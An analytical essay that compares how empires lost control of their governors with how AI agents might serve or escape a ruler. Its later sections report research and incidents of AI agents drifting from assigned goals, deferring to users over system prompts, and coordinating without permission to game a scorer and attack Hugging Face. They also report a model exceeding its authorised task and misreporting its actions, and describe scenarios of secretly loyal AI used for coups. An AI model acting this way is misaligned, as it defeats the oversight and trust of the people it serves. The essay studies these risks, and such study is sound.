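Drought is the best-known rival explanation for the fall of Akkad. In the 1990s the archaeologist Harvey Weiss, who had excavated Tell Leilan in northeastern Syria, argued that people abandoned the city in about 2200 BC because the climate suddenly became drier. Researchers later found a dust layer of roughly the right age in a sediment core from the Gulf of Oman. But such dates are often uncertain by a century or more, nearly as long as the empire lasted. Other northern cities, such as Tell Brak and Tell Mozan, also remained inhabited.

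A drought that began around 2200 BC could not have caused the revolts against Rimush and probably came too late for those against Naram-Sin. It may well have helped to end the empire, because farming on the northern plains depended on rain. It would also have made supervision harder, because a governor who sent little grain could more believably blame a poor harvest.

Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* (2023) quotes the archaeologist Tim Kohler, one of Scheffer's co-authors, who thinks that droughts and catastrophes are often just triggers, and that whether they bring down a society depends on what is already happening inside it. This seems reasonable, but it is easy to say once a society has collapsed. To test it, one would have to compare how well empires that suffered similar shocks had controlled their officials beforehand.

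The closest available comparison for judging the effect of outside attack is between the two halves of the Roman Empire. The West, which had the more exposed frontiers, fell. The East later lost its richest provinces but survived, probably because its aristocrats depended on the state. Invasion seems to explain much of what Rome lost in the West, and the loyalty of officials and landowners helps explain how much of the state remained after such a loss. Outside attack can't explain every collapse, however, since Han China broke up without any major invasion.

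The historical sociologist Jack Goldstone and the historians Peter Turchin and Sergey Nefedov emphasize population more. In their accounts, population growth eventually makes peasants poorer and raises prices, while the upper class also grows and competes for a limited number of posts. The government runs short of money while it has more ambitious men to satisfy.

In early nineteenth-century Qing China, slightly more than a million people held the degrees or titles that qualified them for office, but there were only about 20,000 posts. The timing fits the population-growth explanation less well. Sng finds that real revenue began to fall early in the eighteenth century, but he cites evidence that ordinary living standards did not drop much until the middle of the nineteenth. Population growth may still have mattered by giving each magistrate more taxpayers to extort from.

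Disputes within the elite seem to me the strongest rival for explaining when empires broke up.

In some cases the centre failed first, and provincial officials then acted on their own. In Han China, generals and administrators raised armies after the massacre at court in 189. At Rome, commanders fought over the throne after the deaths of Nero and Commodus. If poor supervision were the original cause, we would expect the revenue reaching the capital to fall before the crisis there. The Qing figures show such a fall, but no comparable figures survive for Akkad, Rome or the Han.

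### Did rulers ever have the control they supposedly lost?

Another objection is that there was no cycle, because emperors never had much control over their provinces. Part of the argument comes from Mann himself, who calls all large agrarian societies "territorially federal". If rulers always depended on deals with local notables, a governor who bargained with the ruler was doing nothing new.

Crooks and Parsons, in *Empires, Bureaucracy and the Paradox of Power*, take a similar view of empires from Rome to the twentieth century. They name three limits on direct rule: tiny staffs, poor communications and, above all, subjects who did not want foreigners to rule them. They also think that adding officials could weaken an empire, because closer control offended the local elites whose cooperation had made it possible to rule.

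British policy in North America is a good example. For decades Britain enforced its trade laws there loosely. After 1763 it tightened customs enforcement and began to tax the colonists directly, and within twenty years it had lost thirteen colonies. Perfectly obedient customs officers would not have prevented the loss, and more zealous ones might have hastened it.

The word "empire" is also a problem. Ciliberti reports the historian Susan Reynolds's warning that it covers states with little in common, many of which relied on alliances and client rulers and had no clear sovereignty over their outer regions. The cycle we see in Akkad, Rome and the Han may partly result from grouping them under one name.

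These objections are strong against the idea that emperors once ran their provinces and later did not. They are weaker against the narrower claim that emperors always bargained but lost the power to dismiss the officials they bargained with and choose others. The Han court bargained constantly with local families, but for more than three centuries it could usually replace an administrator by sending a letter, which it could no longer do in the 190s. Similarly, the Roman emperor Gallienus could not recall Postumus, who was appointing his own consuls.

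Mann expects a successful state to create its own rivals. Wickham points out, however, that eastern landlords sheltered taxpayers too, which suggests that at Rome these rivals made a break-up possible but not inevitable.

### Steamships, telegraphs and railways

If distance caused rulers to lose control, faster communication should have solved the problem. One test is British India, where a letter from London took about five to eight months to arrive in the early nineteenth century, much longer than a message had needed to cross the Roman or Persian empire. By the 1850s steamships had cut this to about six weeks. After 1870 a telegram could arrive within hours.

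On Mann's argument, a governor-general in the age of sail should have been very hard to control, and in some ways he was. Distance let Lord Wellesley go to war with the Marathas in 1803 although the East India Company's directors in London wanted no more expensive conquests. But it did not make him want a kingdom of his own. When the directors lost patience with him in 1805, he went home and made no attempt to keep India, though he had commanded one of the largest armies in the world, half a year's voyage from his employers. Like other British officials in India, he had his family, property and political ambitions in Britain.

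The later cases of two British officials come close to an experiment. In 1878 Benjamin Disraeli's government wanted to avoid wars in both Afghanistan and southern Africa. Lord Lytton, the viceroy of India, had a telegraph line to London, but it did not stop him from sending a mission towards Kabul after London told him to wait. The Afghans refused to let the mission pass, which led to war in November 1878. Sir Bartle Frere, the high commissioner in southern Africa, started a war with the Zulus in January 1879, before the telegraph cable arrived at the end of that year. The colonial secretary complained that he could not really control Frere without a telegraph and was not sure he could with one. Neither Lytton nor Frere tried to keep his territory when his appointment ended.

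Faster travel did help with routine supervision. Alexandra Cermeño, Kerstin Enflo and Johannes Lindvall studied primary schools in nineteenth-century Sweden, where the national government sent inspectors but local and church authorities had their own ideas about teaching. In places that inspectors could reach by train, more children attended permanent public schools and took subjects such as history and geography, which the government wanted taught. This supports Sng's view that distance matters because it makes small departures from instructions hard to see.

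But a superior did not necessarily act on what he learned by cable. The economist Guo Xu studied British colonial governors from 1854 to 1966 and found that, while the colonial secretary could appoint whom he liked, governors with personal connections to him got better-paid colonies, granted more tax exemptions and raised less revenue. These differences disappeared after Britain abolished patronage appointments in 1930. The colonies' distance from London had not changed, so in this case the rules of appointment mattered more.

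China is the hardest case to reconcile with the idea that technology would end local autonomy. It began building a telegraph network in the 1880s. In June 1900 the court declared war on the foreign powers, but the governors of the main southern provinces decided not to take part. They agreed on this by telegraph, with help from the official who ran the network. In 1911 one province after another declared independence, often by public telegram. From 1916 generals divided most of the country among themselves and moved their soldiers by rail.

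Mann had reason to expect this, since he counted telegraphy among the techniques that a state cannot monopolize. A telegraph connects a governor to other governors as well as to his emperor. The Qing court had already lost much of its power over provincial armies and revenue in the 1850s, and the telegraph did not restore it.

### Mann's question about the Soviet Union

In 1977 Mann wrote that industrial capitalism had "dramatically" changed the relationship between state and society. By 1984 he was more cautious about whether this had ended the old cycle. He wondered whether a state that controlled all the institutions that churches, companies and charities had run elsewhere might be able to keep whatever it acquired.

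The Soviet Union came closest to this. Mann thought it could control its provincial agents better than any earlier state had. He noticed that agrarian rebels had tried to escape the state, while Soviet factions such as the technocrats and the military-industrial lobby fought for influence over the leadership in Moscow. He did not claim to know whether that leadership acted independently of these groups or merely enforced their compromises. He also suspected that authoritarian states gave up some reach into society in exchange for despotic power, since neither the Soviet Union nor Nazi Germany mobilised its society in the Second World War as fully as Britain did.

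Mann left open whether the Industrial Revolution had ended the cycle, because he thought his generation might be living too soon after it to judge. He added that in the Western democracies the state's reach had grown enormously without reducing the power of large companies and banks, which had grown too.

Soviet officials could still deceive the centre about a harvest, much as a Roman governor could have tried to do. In the 1980s investigators found that officials in Uzbekistan had for years reported large amounts of cotton that nobody had grown, and that Moscow had paid for it. The republic's leaders had telephones, railways and party inspectors, but they controlled many of the people who counted the cotton.

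In 1991, seven years after Mann's article, the Soviet Union broke up along the borders of its republics, and several of their Communist leaders became presidents of independent countries. The political scientist Steven Solnick compared what happened inside Soviet institutions to a bank run. Once some officials had taken state property and got away with it, others hurried to take the property they managed before nothing was left. This looks very much like agents disappearing with the state's resources. But Soviet officials had stayed under central control for decades, and the rush began only after Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms had weakened the party that supervised them.

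## The argument that AI agents would end the cycle

Soviet leaders could telephone their officials and send party inspectors by train, but the officials were still people with careers and relatives to look after. A ruler who could replace such people with machines might avoid the problem altogether. The obvious candidates are AI agents, which are AI systems that pursue a task over many steps and act through tools, such as software or robots, with little human direction. The argument that they would let a ruler keep what earlier rulers lost has five premises:

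1. Rulers lost power because their agents had interests of their own and the rulers could not watch them.
2. AI agents could do the work of governors, soldiers and tax collectors.
3. AI agents would acquire no local interests.
4. The centre could check them cheaply.
5. No other group would gain the power that officials once held.

If each of the five premises is independently 80 percent likely, the chance that all five are true is only about one in three.

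The formula for the price of an honest official shows why the argument is attractive. An agent with no family or estate would gain less by stealing, so *b*, the amount at stake, would fall. Easier checking would raise *p*, the chance that a theft leads to dismissal. If *b* falls from 100 to 10 and *p* rises from 0.05 to 0.5, the yearly premium drops from 222 talents to about 2. The ruler would then have no reason to let a governor keep the surplus in return for a fixed sum.

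### Obedient soldiers and civil servants

Several writers on AI and government have made parts of this argument, mostly as a warning. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, starts from the fact that even dictators need soldiers to fight for them and civil servants to carry out their orders, and any of these people may refuse. Advanced AI would let a leader replace them with "singularly loyal" systems, which obey one person or a small group. The leader could then stage a coup without persuading anyone to join it, and afterwards replace even the allies who had helped.

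The argument depends on AI that can outperform the best human experts at tasks such as planning and weapons design, and can control robots that fully replace soldiers. In April 2025, Forethought said such systems were far beyond any that existed, but possible within five or ten years. It estimated that by 2030 companies might be able to run millions or even billions of copies, if each copy needed no more computation than a human brain.

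Forethought does not expect AI systems to be loyal to leaders by default, because many people will want them to follow the law. But it thinks leaders may secure that loyalty during a crisis. In one of its scenarios, a country threatened by a rival hurries to buy robot soldiers. The robots' makers train them to obey both the law and the head of state, without making clear which comes first, and the robots follow some illegal orders.

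*Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law*, a research agenda by legal scholars published by Lawfare and the Institute for Law & AI, makes a similar case about the American presidency. A federal employee may refuse an illegal order because he finds it wrong or because a later president could have him prosecuted. An AI agent would have neither reason unless the law required its makers to build in some equivalent. It could also apply the president's preferences to thousands of small decisions he never sees, and it would not leak to the press.

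Both works are about modern states and treat obedience as a danger. Neither bases its argument on agrarian empires, so applying these arguments to governors and tax-farmers goes beyond what the works claim. The extension seems reasonable, though, because a president whose subordinates are slow to carry out orders has a milder version of an emperor's problem. It also depends on AI agents staying faithful to their instructions, which researchers have begun to test. For now, we assume that they do.

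### How much disloyal officials explain

Some rulers did lose power in the way the argument assumes. Ishbi-Erra kept his king's grain for himself, Postumus kept control of the Rhine army, and Liu Yan kept control of a Chinese province. Their rulers could not stop them in time.

But obedient agents would not have saved every ruler. Rome lost Carthage to Vandal invaders, and Britain lost thirteen colonies after it made its customs officers stricter. In China in 189 and Rome in 193, provincial commanders acted after violence had broken out in the capital. Slave soldiers and eunuchs killed or controlled some rulers in their own palaces, where distance could not hide what they did.

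Better supervision could even make a ruler poorer. Ma and Rubin argued that an absolute ruler might keep poor records because officials would not trust him with good ones. The same reasoning applies to merchants. Suppose a merchant can spend 100 talents on a ship that will bring him 130, but he thinks that if the treasury can see the ship, there is a one in four chance that the ruler will seize everything it earns. His expected return is 97.5 talents, which is less than the ship costs, so he does not build it. A ruler with perfect AI inspectors might therefore have a smaller economy to tax, because people who expected him to seize their earnings would invest less.

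### What a ruler would have to replace

The Han emperors appointed only about a hundred administrators, and replacing only them with AI agents would leave the same local clerks and landlords in place. The agents would depend on those clerks and landlords almost as much as the human administrators did. To end this dependence, the ruler would also have to replace the clerks, and probably the men who fetched the grain from the villages.

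Large projects have always needed many people. Hadshar's *Extreme power concentration* gives the example of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs and employed 130,000 people at its peak. Its leaders had to convince those people that the work was at least acceptable. Hadshar expects AI to let leaders convince fewer people, because they could use AI workers instead.

This is easier to imagine for paperwork than for collecting grain or guarding a road. Forethought cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs about $18 an hour to run, and that large-scale production could bring this below $1. It adds that robots still need much technical progress before they can match people at all physical tasks. A ruler could probably automate his tax office long before his tax collectors, and until robots make that progress, his soldiers would still be people who could follow a popular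 general.

Local knowledge is harder still to replace. Unlike a Qing emperor, an AI system could estimate a harvest from satellite pictures, but it would have more trouble finding out which cousin really controls an estate or which village is close to revolt. If it asked local people, they would have the same reasons to mislead it as they had to mislead a magistrate. The Uzbek officials who reported nonexistent cotton harvests could have entered the same false figures into a more advanced computer system.

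### Checking an agent that knows more than the ruler

A ruler delegates partly because his agents know things he does not. *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2025) applies principal-agent theory to AI systems and concludes that this gap in knowledge creates a dilemma. A government wants the most capable agent it can get, but the more an agent's competence exceeds its own, the harder it is for the government to judge what the agent does.

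Suppose an AI governor recommends cutting a district's taxes by a third to prevent a revolt. The ruler agrees, and no revolt follows. He still does not know whether the cut prevented one or he gave up the money for nothing. He could ask a second AI system, but unless he could follow its reasoning, he would have to take its answer on trust too.

An AI agent can also do damage without gaining anything by it. Wuttke and colleagues point out that a system without intentions may still depart from a government's goals because its training data were biased or its objective was badly defined. If a tax system trained on the records of rich valleys overcharges poor hill villages, *b* is zero in the formula, but the villagers may still leave their land. The premium measures only the cost of preventing theft, so it leaves out such mistakes.

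Inexpensive audits would still be a great advantage. An AI auditor could compare every tax bill in an empire with the weather, the price of grain and the bills of neighbouring farms. A magistrate who added a small amount to every bill would be unlikely to go unnoticed for decades.

Many auditors are much better than one only if they make different mistakes. If ten independent auditors each have a 20 percent chance of noticing a fraud, the chance that at least one does is 89 percent. If the ten are copies of one system reading the same records, they will tend to miss the same things, and the chance may be little more than 20 percent. A ruler who used the same system as both governor and auditor might learn even less.

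Veitch (2025), in *Algorithmic A-Legality*, argues that even the harshest state cannot frighten or imprison an AI agent. The premium in the formula kept an official honest because he feared losing it, but an AI agent may not respond to such a threat. Catching an error would still be useful because the ruler could correct the system itself or switch it off, but making an example of one agent would not deter the others.

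An AI system also becomes harder to switch off over time. A government that has dismissed its tax staff loses the people who could take over the work or recognise when the system is doing it badly. The Ottoman treasury had a similar problem with its tax-farmers. Wuttke and colleagues call this "failure by success", because the government loses control after the system works well enough for it to rely on.

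They also ran a survey experiment in Britain, in which people read short descriptions of officials or AI systems handling taxes, welfare benefits or bail. Descriptions of efficient AI increased trust in the government but reduced people's sense of control. When people read that nobody could easily understand, reverse or challenge the system's decisions, both their trust and their sense of control fell sharply. The experiment measured how citizens felt about delegation, so it cannot show whether a government would lose control.

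### Who decides what the ruler reads

Honest reports from the provinces help a ruler only if they reach him. *The Chancellor Trap* (Niu, 2026), a preprint that compares AI with the administration of imperial China, argues that people who handle a ruler's information can govern in his place without taking the throne. Niu distinguishes *auctoritas*, the right to make the final decision, from *potestas*, the practical capacity to govern.

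In one of Niu's examples, the Qin chief minister Zhao Gao presented a deer to the emperor in 207 BC and called it a horse. Some officials agreed with him, some kept quiet, and others said it was a deer. Zhao Gao later prosecuted those who had said it was a deer. According to Sima Qian, officials were terrified of him after that, so the emperor could hardly expect them to report anything Zhao Gao wanted to hide.

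Tang emperors had palace eunuchs pass on military orders because the ordinary bureaucracy was too slow, and the eunuchs came to decide which reports the emperor saw first. They could influence his decisions without forging anything, for example by holding back a report about a famine until he had approved a campaign.

The first Ming emperor tried to avoid such dependence. In 1380 he abolished the post of chief minister and took over the work himself. He is said to have dealt with 1,660 documents covering 3,391 matters in eight days in 1384. At two minutes per matter, this would have taken him 14 hours a day. Later emperors had secretaries attach a draft reply to each document, which the emperor could approve or rewrite in red ink. Approving a draft was much quicker than rewriting it, because to rewrite it the emperor had to study the whole matter again.

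Niu finds all three weaknesses in current AI systems. Developers train language models partly on people's ratings of the models' answers, so a model may learn to agree with its user instead of correcting him. A search program picks a few documents for the model to read, and the user never sees the rest. The model then writes a fluent draft that takes much longer to check than to accept. A ruler with thousands of loyal AI agents could not read all their reports, so he would need a similar system to summarise them.

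These systems don't have to be very advanced to have such effects. The Dutch tax authority used an algorithm to flag possibly fraudulent childcare benefit claims. Caseworkers could in theory overrule it, but families it marked as high-risk found it almost impossible to clear their names. A parliamentary inquiry concluded in 2020 that the authority had done the families an unprecedented injustice.

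Niu's history is persuasive about influence but less so about control. The Tang eunuchs also commanded an army, and Zhao Gao sent armed men into the palace to force the emperor to kill himself. The Ming secretaries had no troops and stayed vulnerable. In 1548 the Jiajing emperor had his recent chief secretary, Xia Yan, executed. Someone who filters a ruler's information can steer many of his decisions, but may need force or some other independent resource to survive once the ruler turns against him.

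Niu also offers data from ten rich democracies between 2016 and 2024, as a plausibility probe rather than a proof. When a country's government put more of its services online, a public database was less likely to record any AI failure there in the following year. A rise of 0.1 in the online services score, which runs from 0 to 1, went with a fall of about ten percentage points in that chance. Digital administrations might be dealing with failures before the public hears of them, but Niu accepts that these countries could simply be safer. The estimate is also imprecise, and a second version of the test uses only six countries. The data do not measure whether an AI system controlled a government's decisions.

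### The people who build and update the systems

Somebody has to build the ruler's AI agents, correct their faults and replace them with better ones. If the ruler cannot do this himself, he depends on engineers and their managers much as earlier rulers depended on governors.

Forethought is particularly worried about secret loyalties, in which an AI system appears to serve its user while working for someone else. The head of an AI company might first replace his engineers with AI systems that obey him. He could then order these systems to make the next generation secretly loyal to him, and that generation could do the same to its successors. Eventually the army might buy robots that secretly obeyed him. According to Forethought, giving a prominent system a secret loyalty without anyone noticing would have been very difficult in 2025, because it took a lot of technical work and the deception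 was easy to discover. The danger grows if AI systems take over the engineering and outside auditors have weaker tools than the company they audit.

A company could also gain influence without a coup. In a fictional scenario by Hadshar, an American company called Apex supplies the AI systems that advise a powerful government council. When the president wants to block a merger that would benefit Apex, the council's economic models predict disaster and he gives up. A few years later, Apex's executives could seize power but no longer need to, because the systems that Apex and its partner control draft most proposals, evaluate the options and determine what the other council members learn.

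The people who build the AI agents would have a source of power independent of the ruler, because they could change them. That power could be more dangerous than the Rhine army Postumus led. He could detach only the provinces he reached, while a single update might affect every governor and soldier in the empire at once.

A ruler could try to solve this by taking over the company, but he would still need someone to run it. In another of Forethought's fictional cases, the American government puts all advanced AI development into one project led by a Dr Reeves. He builds a secret loyalty to himself into every new system, and his robots eventually surround the White House. Forethought thinks a single project would make such a betrayal harder to detect, because no outsider would understand the technology as well as the people in charge of it.

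Forethought recommends that governments buy military AI from several suppliers that do not all rely on the same underlying model, assign different stages of development to different teams, and require more than one person to approve sensitive work. Roman and Chinese rulers divided power among their agents for the same reason, and a modern ruler would face some of the same drawbacks. Forethought notes that a few battalions have been enough for a coup when other forces stayed out of it. If three companies each supplied a third of the army, one company might therefore succeed in a coup unless the other two companies' robots were ready to fight. And if the ruler gave each group of robots a human officer, as Forethought also suggests, he would again depend on the officers' loyalty.

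### When rivals have the same tools

Some steps in Mann's cycle did not require disloyal officials, because other people could copy a technique such as writing. They can also copy AI models. A trained model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, and anyone with a copy can run the model on suitable computers. Some companies publish their weights, and a thief can steal unpublished weights by copying a file.

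How much this would weaken a ruler depends on how far behind his rivals are and how fast the technology is improving. Suppose that rivals always get the ruler's AI six months late:

| Time in which AI capability doubles | Ruler's advantage over his rivals |
|---|---|
| 24 months | 1.2 times |
| 12 months | 1.4 times |
| 3 months | 4 times |
| 1 month | 64 times |

A delay in access to new AI models could be decisive when progress is fast. Forethought pointed out in 2025 that companies were already using new models internally for months before releasing them. It fears that this delay could become an enormous gap in capability once AI systems do most AI research. If progress later slowed, the same delay would matter much less, and the ruler's advantage would shrink even if nobody betrayed him.

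A copied model is also less useful on its own than an alphabet was, because running it takes expensive computers and electricity, while a merchant who had learned to write needed only something to write on. Lawfare expects AI to favour central governments because data centres and weights are easier to control than human skill, which is spread across millions of people. But Hadshar also mentions that competition might give ordinary people access to ever better models, and that more companies could reach the frontier if progress came to depend less on very expensive training. The premise that no other group would gain power seems weakest here, since a ruler would have to keep control of both the models and the machines for generations.

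Veitch, a legal theorist in Hong Kong, goes further and claims that AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the long run. He gives four reasons. The technology crosses borders easily, so foreigners and AI agents can attack a regime from a distance. The regime cannot threaten AI agents with punishment. It also cannot inspire them with loyalty to the nation or the party, because they can only imitate such feelings. Finally, a regime that relies on economic growth for its popularity would be exposed to booms and crashes, and AI would make many of its citizens' jobs unnecessary.

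Veitch's claim about loyalty is the least convincing, because a ruler does not need an AI soldier to love him. Reliable imitation would be enough, and whether AI can provide it is an engineering question. His point about punishment has the same weakness. Cyberattacks would endanger any state that automates its army, but the state could also use AI to defend itself. The threat from unemployed citizens is more interesting, because even a regime whose AI agents all obeyed could face a revolt by people with nothing to lose. However, that regime would have less to fear from a strike, and robot soldiers would not refuse to fire on a crowd. Veitch relies on general reasoning here and does not compare states that use AI heavily with those that use it less.

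### Loyal inspectors for the Han court

Suppose that in AD 180 the Han emperor Lingdi could have replaced every provincial inspector with one who was perfectly loyal, wanted no money and had no family, but had the same powers and staff.

Some things would have improved quickly with AI inspectors. Corrupt administrators could no longer have bribed them, so the court would have had less need for a long chain of supervisors watching other supervisors. When the Yellow Turbans revolted in 184, the AI inspectors could have raised troops and then disbanded them. In 188 the court could have given them a governor's powers instead of sending Liu Yan to Yi province. Tao Qian and Liu Biao, who each came to control a province in the wars that followed, had also arrived as inspectors, so several warlords would have lost their best opportunity to gain power.

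The inspectors would still have relied on local assistants for information about each commandery. They would also have reported to the emperor Lingdi, who was selling offices himself. If an inspector had proved that an administrator was extorting money from his district to pay for his post, Lingdi would have had to choose between protecting the district and protecting his own income.

The court sometimes had the information it needed and didn't act on it. A few years before the revolt of 184, the minister Yang Ci warned that the Yellow Turbans' leader was attracting too many followers. He proposed sending the followers back to their home districts and then arresting the leaders, but the court didn't answer. After the revolt had broken out, Lingdi found the proposal in some old files and rewarded him. The same warning from a more loyal inspector might also have been ignored.

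Many of the men who broke up the empire, such as Dong Zhuo and Yuan Shao, were not inspectors. Loyal inspectors could have reported that such men were raising armies, but someone would still have had to stop them.

The ruler could fix this by making every administrator, general and soldier perfectly loyal too, but he would have to decide whom or what they should be loyal to. Lingdi died in 189 and left the throne to a boy. Within months Dong Zhuo had deposed the boy and put his eight-year-old half-brother in his place. Agents loyal to Lingdi personally would have had no master. Agents loyal to whoever held the throne would have followed edicts Dong Zhuo issued in a child's name. Agents loyal to the dynasty would have had to decide for themselves which boy was the rightful emperor, much as the human officials did.

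In 189, Dong Zhuo controlled the child emperor but could not make the eastern provinces obey him, and he abandoned the capital the following year. If every official and soldier in China had obeyed the throne without question, capturing the emperor would have given him the whole empire.

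## Whether AI agents stay faithful to their instructions

Lingdi's imaginary inspectors were loyal only because we assumed they were. A company that builds real AI agents has to train and instruct them to be loyal, and it may not succeed. The argument's third premise, that AI agents would acquire no local interests, is probably true in a literal sense, since a computer program cannot marry into a provincial family or buy land for its sons. But an agent might stop carrying out a ruler's instructions for other reasons. Researchers can measure four kinds of behaviour that would trouble a ruler much as a governor going native did:

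1. Goal drift, in which an agent gradually departs from its assigned goal during a long task.
2. Deference, in which it follows the people it is dealing with instead of whoever sent it.
3. Unsanctioned coordination, in which agents cooperate in ways that nobody has authorised.
4. Exceeding its authority, in which an agent pursues its assigned goal by means that its instructions do not allow.

Human officials also coordinated with each other and exceeded their authority. The governors of southern China agreed by telegraph to stay out of the war of 1900, and Lord Lytton went beyond his powers when he sent a mission towards Kabul.

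### Goal drift over long tasks

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put AI agents in charge of a simulated investment fund. Each agent's system prompt contained its standing instructions, which were either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. The agent could not do both, because the two goals required different stocks. Every simulated quarter, it also read news stories and emails from unhappy stakeholders that favoured the other goal but did not order it to change.

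The researchers measured how much pressure reduced the share of its money that an agent put into the right stocks. If the share fell from 80 to 60 percent, the drift score was 0.2. All four models drifted. When the prompt just told them to maximise profits, the scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93, so the least faithful agent put almost none of its money into the right stocks. For the emissions goal, the scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.37. A stronger prompt, which told the agent that it had only one goal and should ignore the other, reduced drift significantly in every case. With this prompt, the best agent, based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, stayed almost perfectly faithful through more than 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words).

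Newer models do better on this test. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) ran it on several models from 2025 and found almost no drift over 30 quarters, except in the older GPT-4o-mini. They then let GPT-4o-mini run the fund badly for 30 quarters, gave a newer model the full record, and had it take over. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had been faithful when they started from scratch, mostly continued in the old model's direction. Only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently across the experiments. In one version, several models put new money into the right stocks but failed to sell the wrong ones they had inherited, although their instructions covered the whole budget.

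If a ruler replaced an AI governor that had gone wrong, the new governor would need the old one's records to learn about the province, but reading them might lead it to repeat the old one's mistakes. A smaller experiment by Menon and colleagues, in a simulated emergency room, suggested that this effect depends heavily on the setting.

They also tested whether the agents would follow new instructions. After 15 quarters, they changed the goal in the system prompt from profits to emissions without announcing it. The GPT and Gemini models switched at once. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept pursuing profits, though a version of Sonnet that reasons at length before acting usually switched.

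*Drift No More?* (2025) found that drift levelled off in long conversations, and that simple reminders of the goal made it level off lower. If, say, each exchange corrects a fifth of an agent's existing drift but adds two points, the drift settles at 10 points, where the two effects cancel out. If reminders halve what each exchange adds, it settles at 5. A ruler could easily send an AI governor such reminders every few minutes.

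An AI agent that does well on average can still fail badly in some runs. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long-running agents, describes a test in which agents manage a simulated vending-machine business. Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model sometimes fell into a loop of useless behaviour and rarely recovered. These failures were not clearly connected to how full the model's working memory was. A ruler with many provinces would eventually see such a failure even if the typical AI governor did well.

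Nobody has tested an agent for anywhere near as long as a governor's term of office. The thirty quarters in the simulation amount to seven and a half years of simulated time, not real time. *Emergence World* (2026) argues that results from short, isolated tests cannot safely be applied to agents that run for weeks or months among other agents. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) finds that current testing has no criterion for telling goal drift from acceptable adaptation. Rulers had this difficulty too, since a governor who lowered taxes after a flood might have been using good judgement or helping his friends.

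### Deference to people on the spot

An AI governor would deal with local people every day and might hear from the ruler only occasionally. Menon and colleagues ran a simple test of whom an agent follows in that position. The system prompt told the agent to maximise profits, and the user's message straight afterwards told it to minimise emissions. They ran each model ten times, with no other pressure in either direction.

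GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini followed the system prompt every time. Gemini 2.5 Flash and the standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so very rarely and usually followed the user. Ten runs are too few to establish that a model is reliable, because an agent that obeyed the system prompt 90 percent of the time would still have about a 35 percent chance of obeying it in all ten.

Nobody offered these agents anything. A landlord who wanted a Han inspector to overlook his estate had to bribe or frighten him, but with some of these models, asking would have been enough. The test also shows that a model can be faithful in one respect and not in another. Qwen3-235B came third at following the system prompt, but it readily copied another model's drift.

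Agents that resist a direct request may still give way to a well-chosen reason. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) tested three coding models on pairs of conflicting values. The agents readily abandoned instructions that conflicted with security or privacy, but resisted pressure to give up either one. Comments in the code were enough to influence them, and violations tended to increase over time. Someone who could edit the code might therefore invent a security problem to get an agent to ignore its instructions. Similarly, a landlord who knew that the tax system gave great weight to safety could claim that a survey of his fields would endanger his tenants.

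Most citizens would probably be glad that an agent kept some values under pressure, but a ruler who wanted to read everyone's letters might find such an agent as inconvenient as an official with a conscience.

### Agents that cooperated without permission

In July 2026 OpenAI ran a cybersecurity test in which tens of thousands of AI agents worked on separate hacking tasks. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them exchanged messages on an unauthorised shared board, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

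METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the most detailed study of such coordination so far. METR is an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI working with more than 70,000 of the agents' messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning. This was far too much to read, so they had other AI agents do most of the analysis, and they describe those agents as often unreliable.

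Many of the agents on the board had tasks that were impossible by mistake. They worked together on ways to make the automatic scorer pass them anyway, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked. METR had the reasoning of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour sorted by motive, with more than one motive allowed for each:

| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
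|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions to the task, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared computing resources or passwords | 66 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

METR did not have time to check this sorting carefully, but other evidence also suggests that the agents were quite organised. One agent sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active. Nine of the 30 agents that METR picked at random had received work that originated with this agent. Some agents deliberately ended their runs because the result would give the others useful information.

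The agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task, and sometimes that it was unethical, but this rarely stopped them. One asked the others whether it could email an outside researcher, and gave up the idea when another agent objected. In all the transcripts, METR found only three to six cases in which an agent even considered telling a human what was going on. A ruler who set AI agents to watch one another, as the Han court did with its officials, would gain little if they behaved like this.

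The situation was unusual because the agents' job was to break into computers and many had no honest way to succeed. Most of them also ran on an experimental model that OpenAI calls "highly persistent". But other companies' agents have misbehaved too. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR had already documented dozens of other incidents across the major AI companies.

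The agents' common interest came from the test itself, unlike that of an official who comes to side with the people he governs. Each agent had been given the goal of earning a passing score and could get closer to one by helping the others.

### Exceeding their authority

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model sometimes went beyond its authorised task without checking back, and did not always accurately report what it had done. It also behaved deceptively more often than its predecessor.

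Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* adds that the same model had become better at finishing difficult tasks instead of giving up early. Jain said it was hard to get an agent to push through obstacles and still stay within its limits. Emperors had a similar problem with generals on distant frontiers, who were of little use if they asked permission for every move but could start a war if they never asked.

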